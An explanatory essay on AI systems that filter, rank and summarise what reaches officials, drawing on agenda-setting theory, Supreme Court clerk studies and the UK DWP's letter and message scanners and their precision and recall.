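# AI systems that decide which questions reach a decision maker's agenda

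## What does it mean to control what reaches a decision maker?

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits and pensions, receives about 25,000 letters a day that are not on its own forms. An AI system reads scans of these letters and gives staff a daily list of writers who may need urgent help, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), a public record of the tool.

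These AI systems select what a decision maker sees from a much larger body of material. A decision maker is the person or body with authority to decide, such as a minister, judge, caseworker, chief executive or board. The agenda is the set of matters the decision maker seriously considers in a given period. It is smaller than the inbox, since a letter can arrive, and even receive a reply, without its subject getting onto the agenda. A gatekeeper is a person or system that determines which matters go forward. Private secretaries and court clerks have long done this work. A filter is an AI system that does it by flagging, sorting, ranking or summarising. Unshown items are those the filter leaves out or ranks too low for anyone to read.

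### Attention as the scarce resource

Large organisations cannot do without gatekeepers. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the classic argument for this in a 1971 talk, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Just as too many rabbits leave too little lettuce, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the effort a message requires therefore falls on its readers.

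Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, repeats an example from the same talk about a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister could read faster too. In a passage that *Information and Attention* reproduces, Simon wrote that the "crucial question" was how much information a system could withhold from everyone else, whereas designers usually begin with the information it will supply.

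At two minutes a letter, the DWP's 25,000 letters a day take more than 800 hours to read, a full day's work for some 110 people. Booth (2025), in *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*, reported for the Guardian that human reading used to take weeks. During those weeks, a plea for help presumably waited behind whatever had come in before it, so the backlog was also a kind of filter. No official ever read everything, so an AI filter should be judged against the older and often cruder sorting that it replaces or supplements.

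Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel as Simon, cautioned that if all messages pass through one point, whatever goes missing there is lost to the whole organisation. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch wanted organisations to accept some redundancy, with several overlapping routes by which a matter might arrive, even though this means more reading.

### The two faces of power

Simon treated selection mainly as a problem of efficient design, but political scientists had already begun to treat it as a form of power. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American scholars disagreed about who ran American towns. Sociologists tended to find a small elite in charge, while political scientists tended to find power spread widely. Robert Dahl, one of these political scientists, studied New Haven, Connecticut. His rough test of power was to see who got proposals through and who blocked them in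 actual decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this test detects only the power to win a decision and misses the power to keep a matter from coming to a decision at all.

Bachrach and Baratz made the point with Dahl's evidence. Dahl had concluded that a citizens' commission in New Haven had almost no power because it neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. They answered that the same facts would fit a commission so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would think worth fighting over. Counting decisions cannot distinguish between the two cases. They added that the most successful manoeuvres of this sort leave no trace in any particular decision, and that the people who benefit may not be aware of their own dominance, because nobody has seriously challenged it.

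Political scientists have built formal models of both negative and positive agenda power. Negative agenda power is the ability to keep a matter from being considered, while positive agenda power is the ability to get a matter onto the agenda, or to set the options and their order.

The theory only partly fits a machine. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined "nondecision-making" as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. But they reserved the word "power" for cases where A and B are in conflict and B complies for fear of a penalty that A has threatened. B must also know what A wants. A filter threatens nobody, and a person whose letter is left out may not know the filter exists. By this strict definition, DWP's scanner has no power. The broader idea that procedures can keep some issues off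 the agenda fits the scanner much better.

Bachrach and Baratz also failed to distinguish covert control from the "mobilization of bias", as *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected. The latter is the advantage that standing rules and habits give to some matters over others. The distinction has practical consequences for AI filters. If a manager adjusts a filter so that complaints about one office rank low, that is covert control, and an investigator can look for the manager. But if a filter has learned from years of staff flags in an office where few staff read Welsh, it will also rank urgent letters in Welsh low, even though nobody chose to suppress them.

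The term "agenda-setting" has a better-known use in the study of news media. In a 1972 article, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought most important during the 1968 presidential campaign with the issues that their news media covered most, and found a close match. They argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a story and the story's position. Most later comparisons of this kind have found correlations of 0.5 or higher. A correlation doesn't show whether coverage shaped voters' concerns or the reverse. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), Shanto Iyengar and colleagues described the evidence up to then as mixed and opinion as divided on this question.

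The media effect concerns the voting public, who can also draw on neighbours and their own experience, and can find out what one newspaper left out by reading another. A filter in a government department affects a small number of people who make binding decisions and may have no other way to see the letters it leaves out.

### One letter and six steps

A filter can act at six steps: collecting, discarding, categorising, ranking, summarising and escalating, though few systems do all of them. A hypothetical letter to a benefits department illustrates what can be lost at each step. A man writes two pages by hand, giving his new address. On the second page, he mentions that his payments stopped when he moved, that he is sleeping in his car, and that two neighbours had the same trouble after the local office closed.

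*Collecting* turns paper letters into data. Software converts the handwriting to text, and a smudge may turn "car" into "cot". DWP's system also redacts personal data and protected characteristics before it analyses a letter. This guards the writer's privacy, but in British law the protected characteristics include disability and pregnancy, which are sometimes the reason a person needs help. It is not obvious how the redaction treats such passages, since mental health is among the themes the system searches for. No software can collect letters from people who cannot write or have given up writing.

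*Discarding* removes duplicates, blank pages and files that the system cannot process. If the man sent nearly the same letter two weeks ago, the software may discard the new one as a duplicate, even though his having to write twice is perhaps the most important thing about it. Unless the system logs what it discards, nobody later in the process will know that anything was removed.

At the *categorising* step, DWP's tools check each letter for signs of vulnerability. If they find none, they give the letter one of nine subject labels. If the check misses the car, the man's letter is labelled "change of address", which is accurate but doesn't help him. There may be no label for the closed office, and problems that the designers of the labels didn't think of can't be counted.

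*Ranking* puts items in order. Ranking by urgency or importance, so that staff handle some items first, is usually called triage. Suppose the letter ranks 340th and staff get through 300 a day. If enough new letters outrank it each morning, it will wait indefinitely, even though nobody has rejected it.

*Summarising* might reduce the two pages to "Claimant reports new address; payment query". This is accurate, but it leaves out the car, so the reader can't tell that the case is urgent.

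*Escalating* means passing a matter to someone with more authority. A caseworker who sees the letter can restore the payments and close the case, which is the right result for the man. But the problem at the closed office is a matter for someone more senior, who will hear of it only if a person or a system connects this letter with others like it. DWP's tools also report volumes by theme, where the man's letter would count as one more change of address.

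A total of this sort is an example of what March and Simon (1993) call uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. People in one part of an organisation draw a conclusion from evidence and send it upward without the evidence. Those who receive the conclusion can seldom check it and mostly have to trust it. This gives influence to whoever handles the evidence, often someone of modest rank, and an AI filter can now fill that role.

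Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a present-day version in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. The analyst's assumptions and doubts may weaken or vanish along the way, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake. Hill calls this loss qualification attrition. It doesn't depend simply on length, since a short summary can keep the caveats that matter and a long report can bury them. Hill's account is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens in real organisations.

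### Selecting, recommending and deciding

Selecting means choosing what a decision maker considers, recommending means proposing an answer, and deciding means having the authority to commit the organisation to an answer and doing so. Public bodies rely on these distinctions when they describe their tools. DWP, for example, states that its scanner neither makes nor influences decisions on benefit entitlement. The categories are sound enough, but each has borderline cases.

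The tool in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* is an example of selection, because it flags messages without proposing replies. It flags some of the online messages that reach case managers in Universal Credit, a benefit for people of working age, and the flagged messages appear in red on their dashboards. The tool also recommends in a limited sense, since marking a message in red amounts to advice to answer it first.

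A briefing can recommend an option implicitly. Suppose one sets out three options for a minister, with a line each for two of them and a full page for the third. Almost any minister would understand that the third is recommended, even without the words "we recommend".

A more serious problem is that filtering can amount to deciding. An emergency grant fund might pay out until the month's money is gone, with a filter ranking the applications and an official signing every grant from the top down. The official formally decides, but the ranking determines the outcome for applicants below the point where the money runs out, and the official may never have opened their files. Hill distinguishes forming a judgement from authorising it, and notes that an executive can authorise a commitment without having adequately examined its basis. A human signature therefore shows who had the authority, but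 is weak evidence of who or what shaped the result.

### Precision, recall and F1

A filter that flags items can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing something. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of deserving items that the filter flagged. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

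It runs from 0 to 1 and is sharply lower when either quantity is low. The table gives invented figures for three filters applied to the same 1,000 letters, 50 of which come from people in urgent need.

| Filter | Letters flagged | Correct flags | Urgent letters missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 19 | 31 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Moderate | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
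| Generous | 200 | 48 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.38 |

Staff who work with the strict filter would probably think well of it, because 19 of the 20 letters on their list are real emergencies and they do not see the other 31 emergencies. The generous filter sends them 152 false alarms and has the worst F1 score of the three. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is often the wrong choice. Reading its 200 letters at two minutes each would take less than seven hours. If missing a letter could lead to a death, a department might reasonably prefer the generous filter.

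Accuracy, the share of all letters that a filter classifies correctly, is a poor measure when urgent cases are rare. A filter that flagged none of the 1,000 letters would classify 950 correctly, making it 95% accurate, but its recall would be zero.

Precision is also much easier to check than recall. Staff can estimate precision by noting which flags on their list were justified. To estimate recall, somebody has to read a sample of the items the filter didn't show, and the filter's purpose is to spare people that reading.

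## How much power does control of the agenda give?

A gatekeeper who can only hold matters back has less power than one who also drafts the proposals or arranges the votes. Political scientists have worked out how much less, using simple models in which policies are points on a scale and everyone prefers points closer to their own ideal. The models leave out the shortage of time that gives most office gatekeepers their influence, but they show when agenda control matters and when it gives almost no power.

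### Keeping a matter closed

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed gatekeeping by legislative committees in a 1983 article. Suppose the generosity of a benefit runs from 0 to 100. The decision maker's ideal is 50, current policy is 30 and the gatekeeper's ideal is 35. If the matter reaches the decision maker, policy will move to 50, 15 points from the gatekeeper's ideal. Otherwise it stays at 30, only 5 points away. So the gatekeeper keeps the matter off the agenda, and policy remains 20 points from the decision maker's ideal.

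If current policy were 10, the same gatekeeper would let the matter through, because 50 is closer to its ideal of 35 than 10 is. It blocks change only when current policy lies between 20 and 50, a range twice as wide as the distance between the two ideals. If the gatekeeper's ideal were 45, the range would shrink to between 40 and 50, and if its ideal were the same as the decision maker's, it would never block anything.

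Gatekeeping can also leave the gatekeeper worse off than a veto would. The gatekeeper in the example wanted 35 but got 30, the current policy. *Gatekeeping*, by Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, compares this power with an ordinary veto over the final decision and finds the veto better for everyone involved. With a veto in place, the decision maker in the example could propose 39. The gatekeeper would accept, since 39 is 4 points from 35 and current policy is 5 points away, and the decision maker would also gain. The paper also discusses why any assembly would adopt gatekeeping, and finds that formal gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent. Committees of the US House of Representatives are the textbook example, but members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, though they rarely do. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) treats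 this procedure as a limit on the committees' monopoly.

Gatekeeping in an office usually arises because the decision maker is too busy to look at everything, and the gatekeeper has no formal right to block a question. A minister who knows that policy stands at 30, and dislikes it, can ask for a paper on the subject. The gatekeeper can therefore keep the question off the agenda only while the minister doesn't know there is something to ask about.

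### Take it or leave it

A gatekeeper who also writes the proposal can get an outcome much closer to the one they want. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback set by law, such as last year's spending.

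Suppose the median voter wants to spend 50, with half of the other voters wanting less and half wanting more. If the budget falls back to 20 when a proposal fails, this voter will accept anything up to 80, which is as far above 50 as 20 is below it. The official proposes 80 and wins. If the fallback is 45, the limit drops to 55. For any fallback *q* below the median voter's ideal *m*, the largest budget that can pass is 2*m* − *q*. Once the fallback reaches *m*, no increase can pass, so controlling the proposal no longer helps the official.

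Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can get closer to what they want by giving up some control over spending, a result they admitted looks perverse. If the law requires voters to approve all spending, the fallback is zero, so the superintendent can threaten to close the schools and obtain 100. If the law instead let the superintendent spend 40 without a vote, the most that could pass would be 60. As a possible test, Romer and Rosenthal pointed to Oregon, where the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Districts therefore had very different fallbacks, which their current officials could not change.

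The same arithmetic applies to a minister who receives one option and a deadline. It also applies to the gatekeeper in the earlier example, who wants 35 and could get it by offering the decision maker a choice between 35 and the current 30.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know the fallback. In an office, the person who drafts the proposal often describes the fallback too. If doing nothing would lead to 45 but the drafter describes it as leading to 20, a minister whose ideal is 50 would approve a proposal of 80. The minister would end up 30 points from the ideal, instead of the 5 points that would have resulted from rejecting the proposal.

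### The order of votes

The order of votes can determine a group's decision even when the group considers every option. Three councillors must choose one project. A prefers the clinic, then the library, then the road. B prefers the library, then the road, then the clinic. C prefers the road, then the clinic, then the library. By two votes to one, the clinic beats the library, the library beats the road and the road beats the clinic, so no project beats both of the others. The chair puts two projects to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If the councillors vote according to their preferences, the third project wins, whichever one it is.

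| First vote | Then against | Winner if all vote honestly | Winner if all think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or library | Road | Road | Library |
| Library or road | Clinic | Clinic | Road |
| Clinic or road | Library | Library | Clinic |

If councillors vote honestly, the option that enters last wins. Councillors who think ahead can prevent this. In the top row, A sees that the clinic would later lose to the road, A's last choice, so A votes for the library in the first round instead. But a chair who expects this can still pick the winner by choosing a different order.

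In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that the problem is far more general. His theorem covers policies with two or more dimensions, such as a budget for schools and a budget for roads. Unless some policy can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens, a chair can lead the group from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

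Suppose councillor A would ideally spend £100 million on schools and £100 million on roads, B would spend £200 million and £100 million, and C would spend £150 million and £180 million. The current budget is close to the middle of these three. The chair proposes three changes to it, one after another.

| Budget (schools, roads) | Distance from A's ideal | From B's | From C's | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
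| 150, 127 (current) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 53.0 | |
| 150, 74 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 106.0 | A and B |
| 56, 133 | 55.0 | 147.7 | 105.1 | A and C |
| 232, 242 | 193.9 | 145.6 | 102.8 | B and C |

After three honest majority votes, the council is spending more on each service than any councillor wanted, and all three councillors would prefer the original budget. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to a much wider range of preferences. McKelvey noted that under these preferences too, a chair can generally design an agenda that ends at a policy everyone thinks is worse than some alternative.

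The chair's power depends on several assumptions. The chair has to know what everyone wants, the members must vote honestly, and there can be no limit on the number of proposals. Members must also act on tiny gains. Nobody in the example gained more than 2.3 points from a change they voted for, so councillors who required a gain of 3 would have stopped the chair at the first step. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list these conditions and add that current policy must be kept out of the final vote. British and American parliamentary procedure normally includes it, which here would have restored the original budget unanimously. Under that rule, the chair can do no better than make one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

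Feld and colleagues also proved that votes tend to pull a group towards the centre of its members' views, and that the closer the group is to having an unbeatable central policy, the longer and more elaborate the agenda needed to move it outward. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a real committee decision, concluded that control of the agenda alone can sometimes control the outcome, but that nobody yet knew how often.

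Voting cycles arise in groups, such as boards, cabinets and panels of judges. A single person who prefers the clinic to the library and the library to the road will, if consistent, also prefer the clinic to the road, and will choose the clinic whatever order the options are presented in. Order may still affect one person through tiredness or inattention, but those are psychological effects unrelated to voting cycles.

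### Forty deserving matters and room for twenty

Suppose 1,000 matters reach a minister's office in a month, 40 of them deserve the minister's attention and there is time for 20. If staff drew 20 at random, they would on average pick fewer than one of the 40, so even a mediocre filter would be very useful. But a filter that identified the 40 without error would still have to leave out half of them. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 items from 40. Each of those lists has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, the best possible with 20 places, so nobody could use these scores to choose between them.

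Suppose an agenda has room for 20 of 40 matters. Of the 40, 12 concern a person in immediate danger, 16 concern small losses to thousands of people, and 12 concern slow problems, such as a flood wall that will fail in ten years. A filter that puts severe harm first will include all 12 cases of danger and 8 other matters. A filter that ranks by the number of people affected will include all 16 cases of small losses and 4 other matters. If the two filters fill their remaining places with different slow problems, their lists will have nothing in common, even though both applied their criteria correctly.

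The disagreement over which list is right is about what the minister should care about most, so better data can't settle it. The person who settles it may be a software developer who chose a sorting rule without thinking of it as a policy. The gatekeeper in this office has power even without any conflict with the minister. In Denzau and Mackay's model, a gatekeeper who shares the decision maker's ideal never blocks anything. Here, even a completely loyal gatekeeper must hold back 980 matters, including 20 that deserve attention.

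### Clerks at the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court offers unusually good evidence on human gatekeepers, because it chooses nearly all its cases and one justice's papers record how. In the 2024 term, the Court received 3,856 petitions and granted 73, or 1.9% (Collins, 2026, *How the justices decide … which cases to decide*). Seven of the nine justices share a pool in which one law clerk reads each petition and writes all seven a memo with a recommendation. Any justice can put a petition on the "discuss list". The remaining petitions go on an unpublished "dead list", and the Court denies them without discussion, a vote or an explanation. By custom, the Court takes a case if at least four justices vote to hear it.

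The Supreme Court almost always does what the cert pool memo recommends. David Stras, then a law professor, found disagreement in 1.46% of cases from the 1984 and 1985 terms and 0.86% from the 1991 and 1992 terms, as reported in ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says*. This agreement is poor evidence that the memos influence the Court, because most petitions have no real chance. A clerk who recommended denying every petition in the 2024 term would have agreed with the Court 98% of the time. Stras also found that the justices consistently took more cases than the pool recommended, according to ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In*, so they were not simply approving the clerks' list.

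To measure a clerk's influence, researchers need to know how a justice would have voted without the clerk's memo. *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process* (Black and Boyd, 2012) uses the papers of Justice Harry Blackmun to control for the justices' initial leanings. It finds that a clerk's power to shift a vote depended on the quality of the petition, whether the clerk advised granting or denying it, and how close the clerk and justice were in ideology. For petitions of middling merit, about 27% of the sample, a justice was 20% less likely to follow a recommendation to grant if it came from an ideologically distant clerk. Ideological distance made no difference for very strong or very weak petitions. *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014) finds a similar pattern among petitions that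 reached the discuss list.

Supreme Court justices discount advice from clerks whose views they distrust, at least when the advice is to hear a case. Many votes on whether to hear a case are close, so Black and Boyd think a clerk could still decide whether the Court takes a particular one. Clerks seem to have a similar degree of influence on rulings. *Legal Rasputins* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) found that clerks had a modest influence overall on how justices voted in the cases they heard, but a substantial influence in some of them.

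The effect of timing is harder to defend. New clerks start in July, after a few days of training, and work through the petitions that pile up over the summer. Blake, Hacker and Hopwood (2015), in *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, sampled petitions from the 1987 to 1993 terms and matched summer petitions with similar ones from other months. Clerks made favourable recommendations in 7.7% of cases overall, and summer timing lowered that rate by 2.8 percentage points, or 36%. Blake and colleagues estimated that with the usual rate of favourable advice, the justices would have taken about 4 more summer cases than the 24 they took from the sample. By this estimate, a summer petition's chance of being taken was roughly 16% lower for reasons unrelated to its merits.

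That last figure is less certain than it looks. The 2.8 has a standard error of 1.3, so the true drop could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Blake and colleagues' margin of error for the final estimate reflects only the size of the sample. The effect also disappeared when the analysis graded recommendations by strength. Still, the direction of the effect fits what former clerks say about playing it safe.

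Recommending denial also fits clerks' incentives. Justice John Paul Stevens remarked that clerks take a risk when they recommend hearing a case. If the case turns out to be unsuitable, the Court may have to dismiss it, and everyone will know which clerk recommended it. A clerk who wrongly recommends denial will probably never hear about the case again. Denzau and Mackay's gatekeeper blocks matters to get a different policy, but Blake and colleagues found no significant sign that clerks favoured petitions against judges whose ideology differed from their own. Clerks seem to have kept cases out through caution and inexperience rather than a desire for a different result.

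### Competing advisers in the White House

A president's staff choose which papers, options and visitors reach the president. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed to control this power by making sure that presidents hear from rival advocates. Under "multiple advocacy", the president's office finds an advocate for each serious option and makes up for differences in staff, information and skill, so that the best-resourced department doesn't win by default. It also watches for malfunctions, of which George listed nine. In one, advisers settle their differences in private and then present the president with a unanimous recommendation. In another, the president depends on a single channel of information.

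George called this a "mixed system" because it needs a central manager, who is also a gatekeeper, to keep a debate among rivals balanced. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied how Zbigniew Brzezinski did this job as President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. Using case studies that include the 1977 arms talks with the Soviet Union and the fall of the Shah of Iran, Moens argued that Brzezinski changed from an honest broker between departments into an advocate of particular policies. He would then have had both things that make a gatekeeper powerful in Denzau and Mackay's model, control over what gets considered and a preference about it. Case studies can't show how much this changed policy, because nobody knows what Carter would have decided with a neutral broker.

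Multiple advocacy also takes more of the decision maker's time, and the shortage of that time is what makes gatekeepers necessary. If hearing rival advocates takes twice as long as reading one agreed paper, the minister who had time for 20 of the 40 deserving matters has time for only 10, and the other 30 go unheard. Destler (1972) responded to George by discussing the scheme's limits and drawbacks. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, describes presidents as caught between too much conformity and destructive conflict. It rates a less time-consuming device, the appointed devil's advocate, as of some help but hard to put into practice. It seems sensible to keep full multiple advocacy for the few decisions worth the time.

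### Two objections

The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger objected in 1971 that nobody can study non-decisions properly. The number of things that did not happen is unlimited, and a researcher who says that a particular issue "should" have come up is relying on a personal view of what people need. People who didn't raise the issue might have been content or had other worries. If any silence can count as evidence of hidden power, the theory can never be proved wrong.

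One way to test whether people stay silent about a problem because they are content is to compare places that share it. In a 1971 study, Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949. Gary, where one steel company dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. This makes it harder to argue that Gary acted later because its residents were content, though two towns always differ in other ways.

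Wolfinger's objection is much weaker against gatekeepers who work from an inbox. A clerk or filter holds back a finite set of documents, and a researcher can read a sample of them. Because Blackmun had kept the memos, Blake and colleagues were able to do this with petitions that the Court had turned away decades earlier. Klein and Smith (2026), in *Certiorari Transparency*, propose that the Court make public its decisions on which cases to take, which would save researchers from waiting for a justice's papers. Wolfinger's objection still holds for letters that people never wrote because they expected nobody to read them.

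One objection is that leaders have other channels. Ministers read newspapers, meet members of parliament and have friends who complain to them. At the Supreme Court, Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch stay out of the pool and have their own clerks review every petition, which Collins describes as a possible check on the pool. If two channels each miss an important matter 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time.

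This objection is strong for famous or well-connected people, but weaker for a claimant who is sleeping in a car and doesn't know anyone in parliament. Even among lawyers, access is unequal. Liu and Kastellec (2022), in *The Revolving Door in Judicial Politics*, found that the Supreme Court is more likely to hear a case when a former clerk is the attorney on the petition or on a supporting brief. Other channels are also a safeguard only if they don't all miss the same matters, and AI filters may make that less likely.

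### When the gatekeeper is a machine

An AI system can apply one rule to far more material than any person could read. At the US Supreme Court, the seven justices who pool their clerks to review petitions normally have four clerks each, so a clerk writes about 140 memos a year, and one clerk's odd habits affect only those petitions. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions receives 25,000 letters a day. A rule that wrongly passed over one letter in a hundred would miss 250 a day, and because the same rule excluded them all, they may well come from the same sort of people.

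If many offices buy the same system, they will also tend to miss the same things. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this "algorithmic monoculture" in a 2021 paper, using a model of two firms that hire from one pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own human judgement or a more accurate algorithm that both share. Each may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, but together they may hire worse people than if both had relied on human judgement. This is because the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same ranking if both use the algorithm, whereas separate human judgements would give it a fresh opinion on everyone who is left.

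This result does not carry over directly to government offices, which don't usually compete for letters, but the loss of independent opinions does. Suppose a fault in the benefit rules prompts complaints to five offices. If human staff in each office overlook such a fault 20% of the time, independently of each other, all five offices will overlook it about once in 3,000 cases. A shared AI filter might overlook only 10% of such faults, but miss the same ones in every office. Each office would then overlook half as many faults, but all five would be about 300 times more likely to overlook the same one. The actual gap would be smaller, because real staff share training and handbooks, which makes them less independent, and real filters are less uniform.

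The company that supplies the system also gains some influence over the agenda. Carvao, Adler and colleagues argue that an agency that changes its AI vendor may also change what the system "notices, downplays, or misses". They did not measure this effect, but simple arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose the old and new systems each find 40 of 50 urgent letters, with equally many false alarms. Their scores would be the same, but the 10 letters that the new system misses could all be ones that the old system would have found. An office that compared only the scores would see no change. The vendor need not intend any of this, although it may have an interest in some matters, such as complaints about its own products.

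An AI filter is easier to study than a clerk in one respect. Nobody can give a clerk the same petition in July and again in January with no memory of it, so Blake and colleagues had to match similar petitions to estimate the effect of a clerk's inexperience. An agency can run a filter again on the same letter, or change one detail, such as translating the letter from Welsh into English, and see whether the letter's rank changes. To rerun a past decision, the agency must have kept the letter, the settings and access to the exact version of the model, which the vendor may since have updated or withdrawn. Some language models also give different answers to the same input, so the agency would have to repeat the test many times to tell a real difference from chance.

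## Which letters, court cases and contracts do AI systems put before officials?

Officials have used AI to pick out urgent messages from benefit claimants, letters from vulnerable people, court rulings worth a second look and contracts to cancel. Only the first of these four systems comes with published figures for precision and recall. Those figures mean little unless we also know what happens to the items a system leaves out, because a missed letter that somebody reads the same afternoon does far less harm than one that is archived unread.

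### Two million messages a month

Universal Credit claimants send their case managers about 2 million messages a month through an online journal. Specialist staff used to flag the urgent ones by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The Department for Work and Pensions' filter now flags them as they arrive.

The filter searches each message for a long list of words and phrases, and each one it finds changes the message's score by an amount that the developers calculated from past messages. A standard statistical formula, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the filter flags the message in red. The filter does not use earlier messages or any other information about the claimant. DWP considered using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but had not adopted them for this task by October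 2025.

In 2024 the filter had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%. For every 100 urgent messages, it flagged about 80, missed about 20 and raised about 440 false alarms. A case manager had to open six or seven flagged messages, on average, to find an urgent one. The F1 score works out at only 0.26, but F1 gives false alarms and missed emergencies equal weight.

How many people the missing 20% amounts to depends on how many of the 2 million messages are urgent, and DWP does not give this number. The training data contained 53,635 urgent messages and 5,354,268 non-urgent ones, roughly one to a hundred, but this ratio doesn't show what share of all messages are urgent, because the developers chose how many non-urgent messages to sample at random.

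The training data also have a flaw that bears on the recall figure. The developers identified urgent past messages using flags from specialist staff, who had flagged only messages that contained certain keywords. DWP acknowledges that some urgent messages without the keywords may therefore be labelled non-urgent in the data. For example, if a mother wrote that the meter had run out and the baby was cold, and none of those words was on the list, her message would have trained the filter to associate such words with non-urgent messages.

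If DWP measured recall against keyword-based flags, the 79.7% excludes urgent messages without a keyword. As an invented example, suppose there were 25 of these for every 100 urgent messages with a keyword, and the filter caught 5 of the 25 and about 80 of the 100. Its recall would then be 85 out of 125, or 68%. Its precision would be about 16%, slightly higher than measured, because those 5 correct flags would have been counted as false alarms. DWP doesn't explain how it identified the urgent messages behind its 2024 results. To find the filter's true recall, somebody would have to read a sample of unflagged messages that wasn't limited to those with keywords.

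Case managers can add or remove flags, and the developers can use those corrections when they retrain the model. This should gradually reduce the keyword problem, as long as busy staff take the time to flag messages they have already dealt with. DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling is also a weakness. It probably affects some claimants more than others, such as people with dyslexia or people still learning English.

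According to DWP, case managers review the messages that the filter doesn't flag in the ordinary way, and these are all answered. An urgent message that the filter misses is therefore delayed rather than ignored. DWP doesn't say how long unflagged messages wait, so it is hard to say how much harm the delay does. But under the old system, even a message that staff correctly flagged could wait more than a day for its flag, so the filter is very likely an improvement for the 80 in 100 urgent messages that it catches.

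### Twenty-five thousand letters a day

DWP sorts its paper mail in two stages. The first looks for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug or alcohol misuse. The letters it picks out go on a daily list, which gives only a reference number and the type of vulnerability for each. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases on to the relevant benefit office or a specialist support team, where staff can call up the scanned letter and decide whether to step in. The second stage labels the remaining letters by subject, so that staff know which office should receive each one.

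Both stages use BART, a language model from Facebook's AI researchers with about 406 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. DWP uses a version further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To classify a letter, the system turns each label into a statement, such as "this letter is about domestic abuse", and estimates how likely the statement is to follow from the letter. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model can use a label without having seen any examples of it.

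This approach avoids the keyword problem in the journal messages because the model did not learn urgency from staff flags. But its results depend heavily on how the developers word each label and how likely a match must be before it counts. The label "financial hardship" may not match a letter from a man who mentions only that he has stopped eating lunch.

The developers tested the system on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. They used the same material to adjust the wording of the labels and the thresholds, so the results will tend to overstate the system's accuracy. DWP states that the model "performed without failure" on the test set. Even if that means it made no mistakes, 15 documents are too few to show much. A scanner that missed 18% of letters about domestic abuse would still get 15 out of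 15 right about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes that the 15 are typical of real letters, but synthetic letters are probably clearer than real ones, which may be rambling, badly scanned or mostly about something else.

After launch, staff reviewed the system's results every day and adjusted the thresholds further. DWP reports that precision improved and that performance was stable across themes. It evaluated the system using precision, recall and F1 but does not publish the results, so nobody outside the department can tell what share of vulnerable people the scanner misses. That share may have grown as precision improved, because the usual way to improve precision is to raise the threshold, which tends to lower recall.

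DWP marks appeals against the scanner as not applicable because, it says, the results do not affect anyone's benefit award. That is true of the money, but the scanner is meant to get some people help sooner, so a person whose letter it misses loses the chance of earlier help. That person would also have trouble complaining. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks*, reported for the Independent that claimants are not told about the scanner. DWP's internal data protection assessment stated that people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called it "deeply troubling" to process people's medical records and financial details without their knowledge and consent.

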